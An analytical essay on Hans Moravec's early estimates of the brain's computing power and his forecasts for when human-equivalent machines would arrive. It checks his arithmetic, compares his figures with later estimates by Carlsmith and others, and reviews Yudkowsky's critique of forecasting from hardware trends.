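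In the space essay, Moravec reached 100,000 by a different calculation. He wrote that the cortex handles 10,000 retinal operations a second, "or 3 million an hour", and that a typical computer manages 30 an hour. But 10,000 a second is 36 million an hour, so the ratio should have been 1.2 million. This version omits the allowance for skipping operations, but the arithmetic error has nearly the same effect. Moravec then used the 100,000 figure to reconcile his two estimates. He argued that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so 100,000 PDP-10s for vision agrees with a million for the whole brain. With the hourly figure corrected and no allowance, the whole brain would equal 12 million PDP-10s.

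### Forty-four hours for one picture

McCarthy used Moravec's vision estimate to argue against him. If an image needs a thousand operations and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 (the KA-10 model) can finish the analysis in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that amount of computer time. The newer KL-10 would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy also thought Moravec's factor of 16, which allowed for operations a program could skip, was too small, but even that factor would reduce the KA-10's time to less than three hours.

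Anyone who knew a brute-force method for vision could therefore have run it over a weekend and shown the result. Nobody did, which is good evidence that nobody knew one. The only other practical explanation is limited memory. A single picture of a million points, at eight bits a point, would have nearly filled the KA's main memory, and Moravec had cautioned about storage when he gave his figure of 160 seconds. But a program could have kept its intermediate results on disk, though it would have run more slowly.

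McCarthy's arithmetic refutes the claim that researchers already had the method and lacked only speed, but it does not show that they could have found the method on such a machine. A test on thirty pictures would have taken 56 days, and a researcher usually needs many tests. Processing one minute of continuous vision at ten images a second would have taken three years.

The gap is far wider for programs that learn. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, cites figures for ResNet-152, a neural network that names the objects in photographs. It uses about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19. A computer with enough memory that did a million operations a second could classify a photograph in just under three hours, which happens to match Moravec's estimate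 after his allowance. Training the network on that computer would take about 300,000 years. Naming objects is only part of seeing, but for this part McCarthy was right that such a computer could run the program, and Moravec was right that finding the program takes much more computing power.

### Compute power and compute energy

Moravec's other estimate requires no knowledge of what neurons do. He wanted a measure that would apply to any system, and he took it from information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty. He started from the idea that things that compute a lot change state in complicated and unexpected ways. A stationary rock computes very little because anyone can predict what it will do.

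Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, all equally likely, and that the move takes t seconds. Moravec defined two quantities:

Compute energy = log2(N), in bits

Compute power = log2(N) / t, in bits per second

A device that picks one of eight states every thousandth of a second has a compute energy of 3 bits per step and a compute power of 3,000 bits per second. Doubling its speed doubles its power, and the powers of two independent machines add. Over the long run, compute energy depends on all the states a system can ever reach, so for a computer it is the size of the memory. Moravec compared compute power to a battery's power and compute energy to its capacity. The 1976 paper also has a formula for unequal chances, in which a next state with probability p contributes −p × log2(p) bits. Equal chances give the highest total, so the formula for equal chances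 sets an upper limit.

A PDP-10 can carry out one of 2^5 instructions in a millionth of a second, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage for the numbers in use) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, every millionth of a second, so its compute power is 27 million bits per second.

Moravec considered this an extreme upper limit, because different sequences of instructions often lead to the same state. A program that adds two numbers to a total can add them in either order. To correct for this, he assumed that order never matters. A million instructions, one second's work, can come in 1,000,000! orders (1 × 2 × 3 and so on, up to a million), and he divided the number of reachable states by that. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

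27,000,000 − log2(1,000,000!) ≈ 27,000,000 − 18,500,000 = 8,500,000 bits per second

The calculation is correct, but the result depends on his choice of one second. The same correction leaves 18.5 million bits per second over a thousandth of a second and 5.2 million over ten seconds. Moravec added a little for data arriving from disks and rounded the total to at most 10 million. Time-sharing reduced this to a million for each user. A high-level programming language reduced it by another factor of ten, and an interpreter, which translates a program while running it, left about 10,000. He explained that compilers and interpreters produce stereotyped sequences of instructions, which make the machine more predictable and so lower its compute power by his measure.

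For the brain he made four assumptions, which he described as "not unassailable":

1. The computing happens in neurons and their connections, and not in molecules such as nucleic acids.
2. Evolution has used the neurons reasonably efficiently.
3. A neuron is either firing or not firing, and can change about once every thousandth of a second.
4. There are 40 billion neurons.

If every neuron can switch independently of the others, the brain has 2^(40 billion) possible next states:

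40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second

Dividing this by the PDP-10's 8.5 million gives 4.7 million. Moravec called the result "about a million", which is closer to the 1.5 million obtained from the uncorrected figure of 27 million. In the introduction to the space essay, he compared a million computer steps a second with 40 billion neurons switching a thousand times a second, a ratio of 40 million. He plainly did not care about factors of this size, but they affect his forecast because, at the rate of price decline he assumed, each factor of ten takes another five years.

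Moravec rated animals the same way and put them on a chart with computers. He rated a bee, with a million neurons, at about 10^9 bits per second, roughly equal to the Cray, then an extremely fast scientific computer. He gave a slug, with a thousand neurons, about a tenth of the power of a PDP-10. He rated a living sponge at about 10^5 bits per second, although sponges have no neurons.

### Noise, sums and silent neurons

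Compute power measures how unpredictable a device is, but an unpredictable device may not be computing anything. A circuit that emits 40 trillion random bits a second has the same compute power that Moravec estimated for the human brain.

A useful calculation can also have a compute power of zero. Moravec accepted this, writing that the amount of computing was "in the mind of the beholder". An adult learns nothing from a display that counts 1, 2, 3, 4, but a young child may. Moravec added in the space essay that a calculator would do no real computation for you if you could do the sums in your head before it finished. This is an odd account of computing, since a payroll program saves an accountant work even when the accountant expected every result.

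A more serious difficulty is that anyone who knows a computer's program, memory and input can predict its next state with certainty. By this measure, a PDP-10 running a known program therefore has no compute power. The figure of 27 million applies to the machine before anyone has chosen a program for it. In the space essay, Moravec said he had compared all possible PDP-10 programs with all possible ways of connecting the brain's neurons, because these were the media available to a programmer and to nature.

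Moravec assumed that nature could rewire the brain's neurons freely, so he counted each neuron as an independent switch, but he treated the PDP-10's wiring as fixed. He calculated that if the PDP-10 could also be rewired, its processor, with 100,000 devices each able to change state in a ten-millionth of a second, would have a potential compute power of 10^12 bits per second. A brain would then be worth 40 PDP-10s. In the space essay he put the gain from rewiring at only about a thousandfold, though 10^12 is 100,000 times his figure for the computer with fixed wiring. He also remarked that the machine's compute power would be astronomical if one considered rearranging its atoms.

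Moravec had a practical reason for keeping the wiring fixed. One person can write a program in a few days that would take months to build as a circuit, so researchers were going to use programs. But this means the factor of a million depends partly on how long it took to design circuits in the 1970s.

The count of neurons also has problems, because most neurons are silent most of the time. One estimate that Carlsmith reviews is an average of about five pulses a second, and he suspects that many published rates are too high. A neuron firing at that rate is active in only one of every 200 milliseconds, so by Moravec's own formula for unequal chances it produces about 0.045 bits per millisecond instead of 1. For 40 billion neurons this comes to about 1.8 × 10^12 bits per second, a twentieth of Moravec's figure, and neurons that tend to fire together lower it further. Each pulse uses energy,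 which is one obstacle to all the neurons switching a thousand times a second. Moravec saw no obstacle, although he had himself cited the energy that neurons use as evidence that animals do not waste them.

Other corrections raise the figure. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly twice as many as Moravec assumed. Each has thousands of synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other cells. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, but an estimate that treats each neuron as either on or off leaves synapses out.

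*Back to Bits* (2025) proposes a measure of computing, also in bits, that handles noise better. It uses mutual information, the amount that a machine's output reveals about its input. A noise source scores zero because its output does not depend on any input. A payroll program scores above zero, even if someone who has the figures could predict its output. The measure suits comparisons between different kinds of hardware, but it would not have given Moravec what he wanted. A circuit that merely copied its input would get the highest possible score, while a program that worked for a week to decide whether a number is prime would get at most one bit.

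### Energy per bit

Moravec also used compute power to compare efficiency. Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for producing a bit at a given temperature. At that minimum, a system with the compute power he gave the brain could run on about 10^-7 watts. He estimated that the brain actually uses 40 watts, which makes it about 10^-8 times as efficient as physics allows. The KA used 10 kilowatts, and its efficiency by the same measure was 10^-18. In the Analog essay he corrected an error, lowering the minimum energy by about 30 percent, but these rounded figures stayed the same.

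Single logic gates scored much better than whole computers. A standard gate of the time reached 10^-10, a hundred times worse than a neuron, and the newest kind matched neurons. Moravec therefore thought that existing components could do a brain's work on a brain's supply of energy. The comparison is uneven, as already described, because he scored gates and neurons as free switches but the finished computer by its instructions. It still supports his point that the components of 1976 were not the main obstacle.

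The same physics can also give an upper limit on the brain's computing. Carlsmith reports a calculation by Anders Sandberg, who used a more recent figure of 20 watts for the brain's consumption. Twenty watts could power at most about 10^22 irreversible operations a second (operations that destroy information). Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

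### Moravec's later figures

When he prepared his 1988 book, Moravec dropped compute power as a measure and based his estimate entirely on the retina. In his 2004 history of his own forecasts, Moravec says he found that a computer would need a billion operations a second to do the retina's edge and motion detection. He scaled this up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. His essay *The Universal Robot* gives the same two figures and equates the first with one Cray 2 supercomputer and the second with ten thousand of them.

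Going from 10^9 to 10^13 requires a ratio of 10,000 between the brain and the retina, but Moravec's published neuron counts give smaller ratios. In the space essay he gave the retina 20 million neurons, which makes the ratio about 5,000 if the brain has 100 billion. In 1998 he gave the retina 100 million, which would make the ratio only 1,000.

For his 1998 book, Moravec scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. According to his article from that year, a program needs about 100 instructions for each edge or motion detection, and the retina makes a million detections ten times a second, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so by his estimate matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

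This step probably contains an error. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, but its area is usually given as about ten square centimeters. With his thickness, its volume would be half a cubic centimeter, and the brain would be only about 3,000 times as large. The same method would then give 3 million MIPS. Unless Moravec was counting only a small central part of the retina, switching from neurons to volume should have lowered his estimate.

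He offered Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The machine's 3 million MIPS were a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If his estimate had been ten times lower or a hundred times higher, some other fraction would have seemed just as plausible.

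By 1998 Moravec was using a different measure from the one he had used in the 1970s. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) rates animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behavior. This removes the problems with noise and predictable sums. The direction of the comparison matters a great deal. Moravec estimated that a person working instead as a general-purpose calculator manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second.

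### Estimates since 2020

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are arithmetic operations on numbers that can have fractions. One method is to estimate the arithmetic needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. Another, which Moravec used from the start, is to find a part of the brain whose work a program can already do and scale up from the computing power that program uses. The other two start from the brain's energy supply and the rate at which it moves signals around.

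He gave most weight to modeling the mechanisms, which suggests that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would do, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. He trusted the retina less, partly because it may differ from the rest of the brain, and he noted that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers than Moravec's. (He attributes 10^14 to the 1988 book, but Moravec's own accounts give 10^13.)

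Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He compares this to judging how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an existing one. Someone who counts the bricks learns that this number is enough, but not whether a better design would need fewer.

Two of the newest figures come from this earlier work, so neither is independent evidence that the earlier estimates are right. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a literature that ranges from 10^15 to 10^17, as a convenient unit, without claiming that this much computing would reproduce a mind.

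*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. These correspond to 86 billion neurons that each fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second and require 1,000 to 10,000 operations each time. Like Moravec's 1976 calculation, this assumes that neurons fire at their maximum rate. At five pulses a second, the result would be hundreds of times lower and fall within Carlsmith's range. A second calculation in the same paper, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.2 × 10^18.

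The widest range of estimates comes from people who want to copy a brain in detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) quote 10^15 to 10^30 from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and say hardware requirements remain "radically uncertain".

| Source | Basis | Whole brain, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Neurons as on/off switches | 4 × 10^13 bits |
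| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled by number of neurons | 10^13 operations |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 instructions |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly models of the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, 2025 | Highest firing rates; storage capacity | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Emulation at different levels of detail | 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP |
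| *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, 2026 | Carlsmith's preferred figure | 10^15 FLOP |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, 2026 | Earlier literature | 10^16 FLOP |

### Why the estimates still differ

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ partly because of how authors calculate them. Many multiply the number of synapses by how often a signal reaches each one. Carlsmith found that estimates of this type run from about 10^12 to 10^17, mostly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. The choice of unit also affects the result. In 1996 Robert Freitas got 10^14 bits per second and divided by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's standard word, to reach about 10^12 operations per second.

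A larger part comes from how a program would do the work. Suppose the brain has 100 trillion synapses. Many simulations recalculate every synapse each ten-thousandth of a second, which would take 10^18 updates a second. If each synapse receives five signals a second, a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives would make 5 × 10^14 updates a second, 2,000 times fewer for the same brain. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise expect such event-driven programs to reduce the computation needed by a few orders of magnitude, though less in networks where many neurons fire at once.

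The largest differences concern how much biological detail matters. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest common model of a firing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A model that follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane can take more than a thousand, and one that divides the cell into many compartments takes even more. Moravec's 1998 figure equals one instruction per neuron per millisecond, less than any of these. He acknowledged that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, but he assumed that efficient programs could imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together without copying each one. His low figure may be enough if that is possible, but the requirement could be many orders of magnitude higher if the chemistry inside cells matters.

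A single number for speed also leaves out memory and communication. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer at a sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That was about 1 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum, because most of the difficulty lay in storing the synapses and delivering tiny messages between processors. The rate measures how fast the machine ran, not how much work each second of brain activity required, so it is not an estimate of what a brain needs. The simulation also did not think. Its neurons were of the simplest kind, its detailed wiring was drawn at random to fit brain scans, and its synapses never changed, so it could not learn.

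Moravec's chart plotted memory as well as computing power, while later discussions in FLOP/s often leave memory out. In 1998 he estimated the brain's memory at 10^14 bytes, allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^15. Estimates of memory therefore differ much less than estimates of speed, at least among people who expect synapses to hold most of the brain's information.

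Experiments could narrow the range by showing which details a working copy of a nervous system can leave out, but they have not yet done so even for very small ones. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in many different situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce some specific behaviors.

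Better recordings may not be enough. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a microprocessor that went on sale in 1975, while Moravec was working on his estimates. They could observe and alter every part of it. They found interesting patterns in the data, but the methods did not give a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

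## From falling prices to a date for human-level machines

Moravec estimated that a brain had a million times the computing power of a PDP-10. To turn that into a date, he needed to know how fast computing was getting cheaper, which he worked out from the price of transistors, the electronic switches inside a computer.

### Tenfold every five years

Moravec charted the price of a transistor from 1950 to 1976. It was $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and eight cents in 1965, when manufacturers were already putting several transistors on one chip. By 1976 a pocket calculator cost $5, or about a twentieth of a cent per transistor. The price per transistor had fallen 200,000-fold in 25 years, or tenfold every 4.7 years, which Moravec rounded to five. On the same chart, the price of small computers fell from $100,000 in 1962 to $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974, or tenfold every six years,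 though the later ones were also faster.

He noticed that prices sometimes dropped faster. When a part became cheap enough for a mass market, manufacturers competed hard and produced it in huge numbers, and he thought its price could then fall a hundredfold in five years. This had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening with calculators and digital watches. He expected processors to be next, because manufacturers were starting to put them in stoves, washing machines and sewing machines. He therefore forecast a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing over the next five years and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that, a thousandfold in all.

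Moravec forecast that processor prices would fall a hundredfold in five years, faster than anything on his chart. Simple calculators fell from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a factor of 40 in six years. Memory chips fell from one cent a bit in 1972 to a tenth of a cent in 1975, a rate that would give a factor of 46 in five years. He expected the steeper fall because cheap processors have more uses than radios or calculators. At the steady rate of tenfold every five years, a thousandfold fall would take fifteen years instead of ten.

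Moravec saw no danger of the trend slowing, and named the technologies he expected to continue it. Several of them had little lasting success. Magnetic bubble memory lost its market in the 1980s, and IBM abandoned its superconducting computer project in 1983. Integrated injection logic, which he rated as efficient as neurons, lost out to CMOS, which he rated only twice as efficient as standard gates. Prices kept falling anyway, mostly because manufacturers kept making ordinary transistors smaller, which he had also expected.

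### A million small computers

Moravec took his starting price from the LSI-11, a small computer on a circuit board that Digital Equipment Corporation sold in large quantities for under $500. Another $500 would buy more memory. He described the result as a respectable machine "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10", for $1,000. The forecast then follows in three steps:

1. A million of these machines match a brain, so in 1976 human equivalence in the hardware sense costs $1 billion.
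2. By 1981 the price has fallen a hundredfold, to $10 million.
3. By 1986 it has fallen another tenfold, to $1 million, about the price of a medium-large computer in 1976.

He kept the phrase "ten years" when he revised the Analog essay in 1978, which moved the date to 1988 without any new argument.

"Somewhat less powerful" understated the gap between the LSI-11 and the PDP-10. The LSI-11 took about three and a half microseconds to do a simple addition, and it worked on 16 bits at a time, compared with the PDP-10's 36. With the extra memory it would have held about 590,000 bits, a sixteenth of the KA's main memory. The price covered only bare boards, without power supplies, disks or anything to connect one computer to another.

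### Connecting the processors

Moravec gave the connections far more thought than the price. Connecting every pair of a million processors directly would take about 500 billion wires. He instead proposed the sorting network he adapted from Batcher. Each part of the network receives two numbers, one bit at a time with the most significant bit first, and passes them on unchanged until it reaches a bit where they differ. From then on it sends the smaller number out on one wire and the larger on the other. Each part needs about 20 logic gates.

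Layers of these parts can merge two sorted lists into one. A sorter first merges single numbers into pairs, then pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on. Merging into pairs takes one layer, into fours two layers, into eights three. For N numbers there are log2(N) rounds of merging, so the total number of layers is 1 + 2 + ... + log2(N). Each layer has N/2 parts, which gives:

Parts in a sorter = N × log2(N) × (log2(N) + 1) / 4

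To deliver messages, Moravec used two sorters with some circuitry between them:

1. The first sorter arranges all the messages by destination, with the most urgent first for each destination.
2. A merger adds one blank message for each processor, placed just ahead of the real messages addressed to it.
3. A row of exchangers looks at neighboring messages. Where a blank stands directly before a real message for the same processor, they swap contents.
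4. The second sorter puts everything back in the order of the senders. Each processor gets back either a blank, which means its message got through, or its own message, which means a more urgent one won. On a second wire it receives the most urgent message sent to it, if there was one.

With about a million processors, N is 2^20, or 1,048,576, and log2(N) is 20.

First sorter: 1,048,576 × 20 × 21 / 4 ≈ 110 million parts

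The second sorter handles twice as many messages, since each processor now has a blank as well.

Second sorter: 2,097,152 × 21 × 22 / 4 ≈ 242 million parts

The merger adds 22 million parts, for a total of 374 million, or 357 per processor. With up to 32 parts in a chip package, Moravec counted 12.75 packages per processor. A network for 1,024 processors would need about four packages per processor, so connecting a thousand times as many processors only triples the number of packages needed for each one.

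Moravec judged the network affordable because it would cost no more than the processors. But his forecast has each small machine costing a dollar by 1986, so each of its 12.75 packages would have to cost less than eight cents. A package with 48 metal pins does not get a thousand times cheaper just because the circuits inside it shrink. Moravec avoided this problem by remarking that a thousand big, fast processors would be enough, and that probably nobody would need to build the million-processor version within the decade. Each of these larger processors would cost $1,000, so its four packages would add little to the expense.

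### Human equivalence for the price of a calculator

In the Analog essay, Moravec wrote that human equivalence should reach "the pocket calculator price range" fifteen years after the million-dollar machine. His steady trend of a tenfold fall every five years would lower the price from $1 million to $1,000 in that time. That was the price of a four-function calculator in 1966, according to his chart, but by 1976 the price was $5.

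A fall from $1 million to $5 is 200,000-fold and would take more than 26 years at the steady rate. To reach $5 in fifteen years, the price would have to fall tenfold about every 2.8 years. Two more price explosions of a hundredfold each and one ordinary tenfold fall would bring it close, to $10. Moravec expected cheaper and better robot labor, along with further engineering, to keep the price falling steeply, but he gave no rate. Whether the price reached $5 matters little for his argument about displacement, since even a $1,000 machine would cost far less than a year of human work.

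### How the dates moved

By late 1978 Moravec had a different calculation. His space essay starts from the largest scientific computers, which cost $10 million each and were 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Ten thousand of them would match a brain for $100 billion, "an offer easily refused." He now assumed only the steady trend, a 10,000-fold fall in price over twenty years, which would bring a machine that matches a brain down to $10 million by the 21st century. His new starting price was a hundred times the one in the Analog essay.

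He also expected specialized circuits to bring the price down to a year's salary within the same twenty years. A year's pay in the United States was then somewhat over $10,000, so the circuits would have to cut the price by a factor of several hundred. This is consistent with the thousandfold gain he credited to rewiring a computer's components for one task.

The space essay also contains his first separate date for full human equivalence. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to worms, another 300 million to get to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to get to people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers thirty years later and, in his judgment, semi-intelligent programs after about thirty more. He therefore expected another thirty years to bring "truly smart machines", in 2010. The argument, which does not use computing power, depends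 on matching thirty years of engineering to 300 million years of evolution, with only three steps on each side, and on the judgment that the programs of 1978 were comparable to a simple vertebrate.

| Text | Date | Price | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog essay | 1986–88 | $1 million | Hardware; thinking machines too, if software keeps pace |
| Analog essay | 2001–03 | That of a pocket calculator | Human equivalence |
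| Space essay, 1978 | By the 21st century | $10 million | Hardware |
| Space essay, 1978 | 1998 | A year's salary | Human-equivalent machines, with specialized circuits |
| Space essay, 1978 | 2010 | None given | "Truly smart machines" |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Before 2010 | $10 million | Hardware, 10^13 operations a second |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | About 2028–30 | $1,000 | The same hardware; humanlike performance |
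| 1998 book | About 2038 | $1,000 | Humanlike competence, 10^14 operations a second |

Moravec's 1988 book forecast a price of $1,000 by 2030, but *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) and his 2004 history both give that price as $10,000. The 2004 history also dates the hardware forecast in the 1998 book to about 2030, several years earlier than the preface does. At the end of the 1990s, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec allowed until 2050 for robots to start rivaling human intelligence.

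Moravec's later dates differ from his early ones mainly in who would own the machine. In 1976 he asked when a laboratory could buy a brain's worth of computing for the price of a large computer, but by 1988 he was asking when an ordinary researcher would have that much on a desk. He had watched colleagues use falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. Groups replaced shared mainframes with minicomputers, and individuals then got workstations, so "in AI research, power per computer was falling!" In his 2004 history, Moravec estimates that the computers available to AI and robotics researchers in the mid-1980s still ran at about 1 MIPS, though they cost tens of thousands of dollars instead of a million. He had first expected a machine as powerful as a million PDP-10s by then, but a typical researcher's computer was about as powerful as one.

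The estimated waiting time also grew. It was ten years in 1976, 32 years in 1978, and forty years in both 1988 and 1998.

### What a million dollars bought

Later measurements support Moravec's steady rate. The economist Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold every 5.3 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reads Nordhaus's figures for the 1980s and 1990s as tenfold every four years. It also notes that an axis on one of his charts seems to be mislabeled by about seven powers of ten, so the rates are safer to use than the levels. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, reports a millionfold increase in power per dollar between 1940 and 1980, which works out to tenfold every 6.7 years, with faster growth afterward.

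By AI Impacts' estimate, computing prices fall about 300-fold in ten years, whereas Moravec forecast a 1,000-fold fall. That difference alone would have put his date for human-level machines off by only two or three years, but the date was wrong by much more.

| Machine | Price | Operations a second | Bought by $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 (KA), when new | $500,000 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 |
| LSI-11, as Moravec rated it in 1976 | $1,000 | Nearly 10^6 | Nearly 10^9 |
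| Large scientific computer, 1978 | $10 million | 10^8 | 10^7 |
| *Moravec's forecast for 1986* | *$1 million* | *10^12* | *10^12* |
| Apple iBook, 1999 | $1,600 | 5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^11 |
| Virginia Tech cluster, 2004 | $6 million | 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, 2022 | $1,600 | 8 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^16 |

Virginia Tech built its cluster from 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers, at what Moravec calls a record low cost. From the large scientific computers of 1978 to this cluster, the computing power that a million dollars bought rose 170,000-fold in 26 years, or tenfold every five years. The first forecast had this trend almost exactly right, but its starting price was wrong. It assumed that a million dollars' worth of LSI-11s had a hundred times the power of a million dollars' worth of any large computer. At tenfold every five years, a hundredfold overestimate makes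 the forecast date ten years too early.

Extrapolating backward from the cluster at that rate suggests that a million dollars first bought 10^12 operations a second in about 2002 or 2003. Extrapolating forward from the iBook also gives 2002. Consumer prices in the United States roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000, so a million dollars of 1976 money would have bought the target by about 2000. The hardware therefore came roughly fifteen years later than Moravec first expected. The space essay's forecast was much closer. Ten million dollars would have bought enough iBooks to pass the target by about 1997. In late 1996 ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories that cost around $50 million, became the first machine to sustain a trillion operations a second. At the usual rate, its price would have fallen to $10 million by about 2000.

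These dates mix several units. The KA's speed is in instructions, many of them simple, while the supercomputers' speeds are in floating-point operations on a standard problem. The graphics card's figure is a theoretical maximum for work that splits into thousands of parallel pieces. The choice of measure can matter a lot. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, a later paper by Nordhaus, puts the total improvement since calculation by hand at anywhere from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. The gap between those figures equals eight years of progress at Moravec's rate. The target is uncertain as well. If it is Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second instead of 10^12, a million dollars' worth of graphics cards reached it at peak speed by about 2010.

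Moravec's later hardware forecasts turned out too cautious. He expected a computer capable of 10^13 operations a second to cost $10 million before 2010, and Virginia Tech had one for $6 million by 2004. He expected that speed to cost $1,000 by 2030, but in 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card with that peak speed for $700. Even the higher figure in his 1998 book, 10^14 operations a second, was reached in January 2025 by a card that cost $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. But the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about a three-thousandth of the 10^14 bytes that Moravec estimated for a brain.

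Computing prices are still falling. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chips and rented cloud computing into account and found that the long decline in the cost of computation began to slow in the mid-2010s.

### Waiting for the programs

Around 2002, anyone with a million dollars could have bought the machine described in the Analog essay, but nobody had a program that would have made it think like a person. Moravec had dealt with software in one sentence, asking the reader to "suppose further that software development keeps pace". His date of 1986 or 1988 for thinking machines was therefore based on a calculation about hardware and only a supposition about software. He was more open about this in the space essay, where he wrote that how soon the right programs will appear "is a matter of controversy."

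One reason for the gap is that Moravec estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. A machine doing 10^12 operations a second would have needed more than 3,000 years to train it.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacks this whole way of forecasting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, presents his case as a series of imaginary conversations, the first of them with Moravec in 1988. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly human equivalence in the full sense.) He argues that the arrival date depends on three things:

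1. How much computing power is available, which one can measure and extrapolate.
2. How fast people learn to build minds, which is much harder to measure.
3. How much computing power a mind needs at each level of that knowledge, about which almost nobody knows anything.

Ignorance of any one of them is enough to make the date unreliable. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec replies that mistakes hardly matter on an exponential curve, where an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by only about seven years. This is a good defense for the hardware, and it explains why Moravec worried so little about factors of ten. But it works only if the required computing power is a fixed number that has been badly estimated, and Yudkowsky's third item makes that number depend on what people know. He is confident that skilled designers could build a mind with fewer operations per second than a brain usefully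 performs, and unskilled ones might fail with any amount of computing power.

The long training time of GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky, since even someone with exactly the right figure for the brain would have had to know the training method to work out how much computing was needed. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman defends treating computing power as the most important factor in forecasts. He thinks it accounts for more of the progress in AI than human effort does, because it has grown by many powers of ten and human effort by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replies that even a constant number of researchers produces a growing stock of ideas.

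### Whether Moravec predicted 2010

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with Moravec announcing that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts." Several readers objected that he had not written this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted what he took to be the source, the sentence on a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He read the book as forecasting large effects between 2010 and 2030, "with broad error bars." Daniel Kokotajlo cited a comment pointing to a section of the book headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. The writer gwern added that in 1998 Moravec treated the arrival of cheap hardware as the point when serious research could begin, and did not estimate how long that research would take.

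Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec might have produced an updated version of the same wrong argument, after watching ten more years go by. That may answer gwern, but it doesn't address the sentence from 1988. The critics are right about *Mind Children*, in which 2010 is the date for a supercomputer. Yudkowsky turned it into a date for thinking machines. He also wrote that the hardware came in 2008, which is a few years too late given what Virginia Tech had built by 2004.

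In the 1978 space essay, Moravec did predict intelligent machines by 2010, but he based that date on the analogy with evolution. The Analog essay fits Yudkowsky's complaint best, because in it thinking machines appear as soon as the hardware is affordable.

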